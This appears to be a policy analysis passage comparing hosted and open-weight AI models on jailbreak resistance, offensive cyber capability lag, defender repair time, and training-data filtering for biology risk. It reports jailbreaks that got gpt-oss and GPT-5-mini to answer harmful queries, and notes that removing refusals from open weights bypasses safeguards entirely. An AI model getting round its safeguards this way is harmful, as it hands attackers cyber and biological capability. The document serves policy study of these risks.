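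The security company Mindgard reported a jailbreak of Kimi 2.6 to its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, and got no reply. Even a quick fix wouldn't have reached the copies people already had.

Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. The poor results on the terrorism benchmark in *Guardrails Under Test* probably also reflect mainly open-weight models, since they made up 23 of the 27 tested.

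A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore ask what the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that it still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level for biology. That was a good reason to think the release added little danger at the time. The same reasoning won't hold for every later model, because FAR.AI's research summary *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* reports that larger models show increasingly dangerous abilities once somebody removes their safeguards.

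### Fifteen times easier to jailbreak?

Davies gave his talk after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, probably later that year. The summary of the talk includes a 15-fold difference between open-weight and closed models, but Davies gives no such ratio in the transcript. He says only that his team had seen much less progress where attackers can manipulate the weights. He measures difficulty by attack time throughout, so 15 may be a ratio of hours, but the figure is hard to rely on without knowing which models and requests it covers.

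In an NBC News test from October 2025, two open-weight gpt-oss models gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries under a jailbreak, while GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*. No failures in 20 tests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so the gpt-oss models were probably at least seven times as likely to comply as GPT-5. But the jailbreak also worked on GPT-5-mini, another hosted model, in 49% of attempts, about half the gpt-oss rate. Gray Swan's tracker of December 2026 also found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation, though the figures in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* are mainly about prompt injection.

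Any ratio of this kind probably understates the difference, because someone who can remove a model's refusals doesn't need to jailbreak it.

### How far behind the substitutes are

The best measurements of the capability gap between open-weight and hosted models come from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had the models attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

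One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which evidently lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI regards the network results as the weaker evidence. It also says its results can't be used to infer capabilities other than cyber, or to predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

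A lower price partly makes up for the lag. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make almost 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Later that month, the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the best US models, which the testers ran with their system-level safeguards off. On the same 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, and the two best hosted models completed it in six and seven. The largest difference was in developing exploits. In 41 tasks, K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Someone who jailbroke one of those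 models that summer would have gained an ability that the leading open-weight models apparently lacked. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot later released its weights (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

The gap may have narrowed quickly. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained by having it practise finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked third, behind those two, on a test of exploit development. These are Z.ai's own results, and the CyberGym lead is less significant than the ranking suggests. OpenAI measured Sol at 83.6% on CyberGym with blocking turned off, and if Z.ai tested the public version of Fable 5, that model's classifiers would have passed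 much of the work to an older model.

Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 by about early September. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says the model reaches Mythos's level by all measures, though he adds that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. If he is right, a downloadable equivalent appeared roughly five months after Anthropic first gave its partners Mythos Preview. That gap is within AISI's range.

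### What a few months are worth to defenders

Supporters of strong safeguards on the leading models reply that a delay is worth having. The most capable models would add the most to an attack, and while attackers can't easily use them, defenders can find flaws and repair them. If defenders repair a constant fraction of the remaining flaws each month, then

share repaired = 1 − e^(−lead / average repair time)

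If flaws take two months to fix on average, a four-month lead leaves time to fix 86% of them, and a seven-month lead 97%. If they take a year on average, the shares fall to 28% and 44%.

Real repair times vary at least this much. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Anthropic, found that fixes for Firefox took a median of 19 days to reach a release, while companies typically need many weeks or months to deal with flaws in their own systems. Repairs fell far behind discoveries in Project Glasswing, which looks more like the slow case. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes a similar point about who gains from open models, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

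The autumn of 2026 was the first real test of this reply, and the result is unclear. Early in October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released openly in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". Epoch AI, a research group, also used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert still largely holds his view, but says he is nervous about it. He notes that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site, and he sees the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures are hard to interpret because each one tells both defenders and attackers about a flaw. Nobody knows how much worse October would have been if attackers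 had gained the same abilities in April.

Open weights also help defenders, as they did when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it at least as likely that they make safeguards harder to develop.

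### Why the reply is weaker for biology

AISI's estimate of the lag doesn't apply to biology, where the evidence is thinner. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. If that is right, the leading developers have about as much of a head start in biology as in cyber, but they can do far less with it.

New vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting outbreaks take years, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. If these measures take five years on average, the formula above gives 6% for a four-month lead and 11% for a seven-month one. Dangerous knowledge also stays useful, while a software exploit loses its value as people install the patch. Once an open-weight model can do everything a particular biological project needs, better safeguards on newer models no longer protect against that project.

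Delay still has some value. Suppose unguarded access to a certain ability creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Delaying that access by six months avoids about half a percentage point of risk, which matters a great deal if millions of people could die. But the annual risk afterwards is as high as it would have been without the delay. In cybersecurity, defenders may be able to use the delay to reduce the risk permanently. In biology, a lasting remedy has to apply to the open-weight models themselves.

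### Standards and missing knowledge

One proposal is to bring the weaker hosted models up to a common minimum. Models have different weaknesses, so an attacker can take a request that one model refuses to another. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, calls this shopping around. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts and use it to decide which models need more testing. This would remove the weakest hosted substitutes but wouldn't restrict abilities that open-weight models also have, so its value, like that of any safeguard, depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks also reportedly didn't cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web.

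The other proposal is to filter the training data, so that a model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if its refusals are removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology before training and tested the resulting models on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They scored low on those questions without scoring worse on general ability. The models also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. According to the team's EleutherAI account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, this material consisted of biology papers labelled by experts, which would be about 30,000 papers at 10,000 tokens each. The filter also removed a good deal of harmless text, with little effect on performance, and the team expects better filters to remove less.

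Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resists attacks much better than refusal training does, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just getting the model to reveal it. But a filtered model can still read the missing papers if it has web access. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its worst-case biology test, and an attacker could do the same with a filtered model.

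Results are less encouraging for specialised biological models, which learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of prose. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that knowledge excluded by filtering can in some cases return quickly. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but may not withstand further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them, and warns that coding agents are reducing the skill needed to undo it.

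Filtering training data suits cybersecurity even less, because a model that is good at programming already has much of the skill needed to find security flaws. Some developers also want their models to have this ability, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3. And if four leading developers filter their data but a fifth does not, attackers will use the fifth developer's model.

### What each view has to assume

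Anthropic and others who think layered classifiers can withstand jailbreaks must assume that the model behind the classifiers can do substantially more than any model attackers can run without classifiers. Judging by Kimi K3's results, this was true of the best US models in cybersecurity in July 2026, but it became less certain with GLM-5.3. It may become true again with each new generation, so classifiers have to be strong at launch, when a model's lead is greatest, and the developer can relax them as the lead shrinks. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 already allow for this to some extent, because they depend partly on what other models can find.

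The pessimists' argument that experts can break safeguards holds whether or not other models are available. But AISI hopes strong safeguards will provide time to prepare, and that time depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. If an equally good open-weight model is available, it hardly matters whether the hosted model's safeguards take ten minutes or seven hours to break.

Supporters of verified access must assume that people who fail the check can't get the same ability elsewhere. Otherwise the check burdens almost entirely honest users, and a penetration tester waits weeks for approval while criminals use a downloaded model. When substitutes exist, developers also have more reason to approve defenders quickly and generously. A developer can restrict a hosted model indefinitely, but it can restrict an open-weight model only until it releases the weights. Z.ai at first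 limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, and within weeks anyone could download it.
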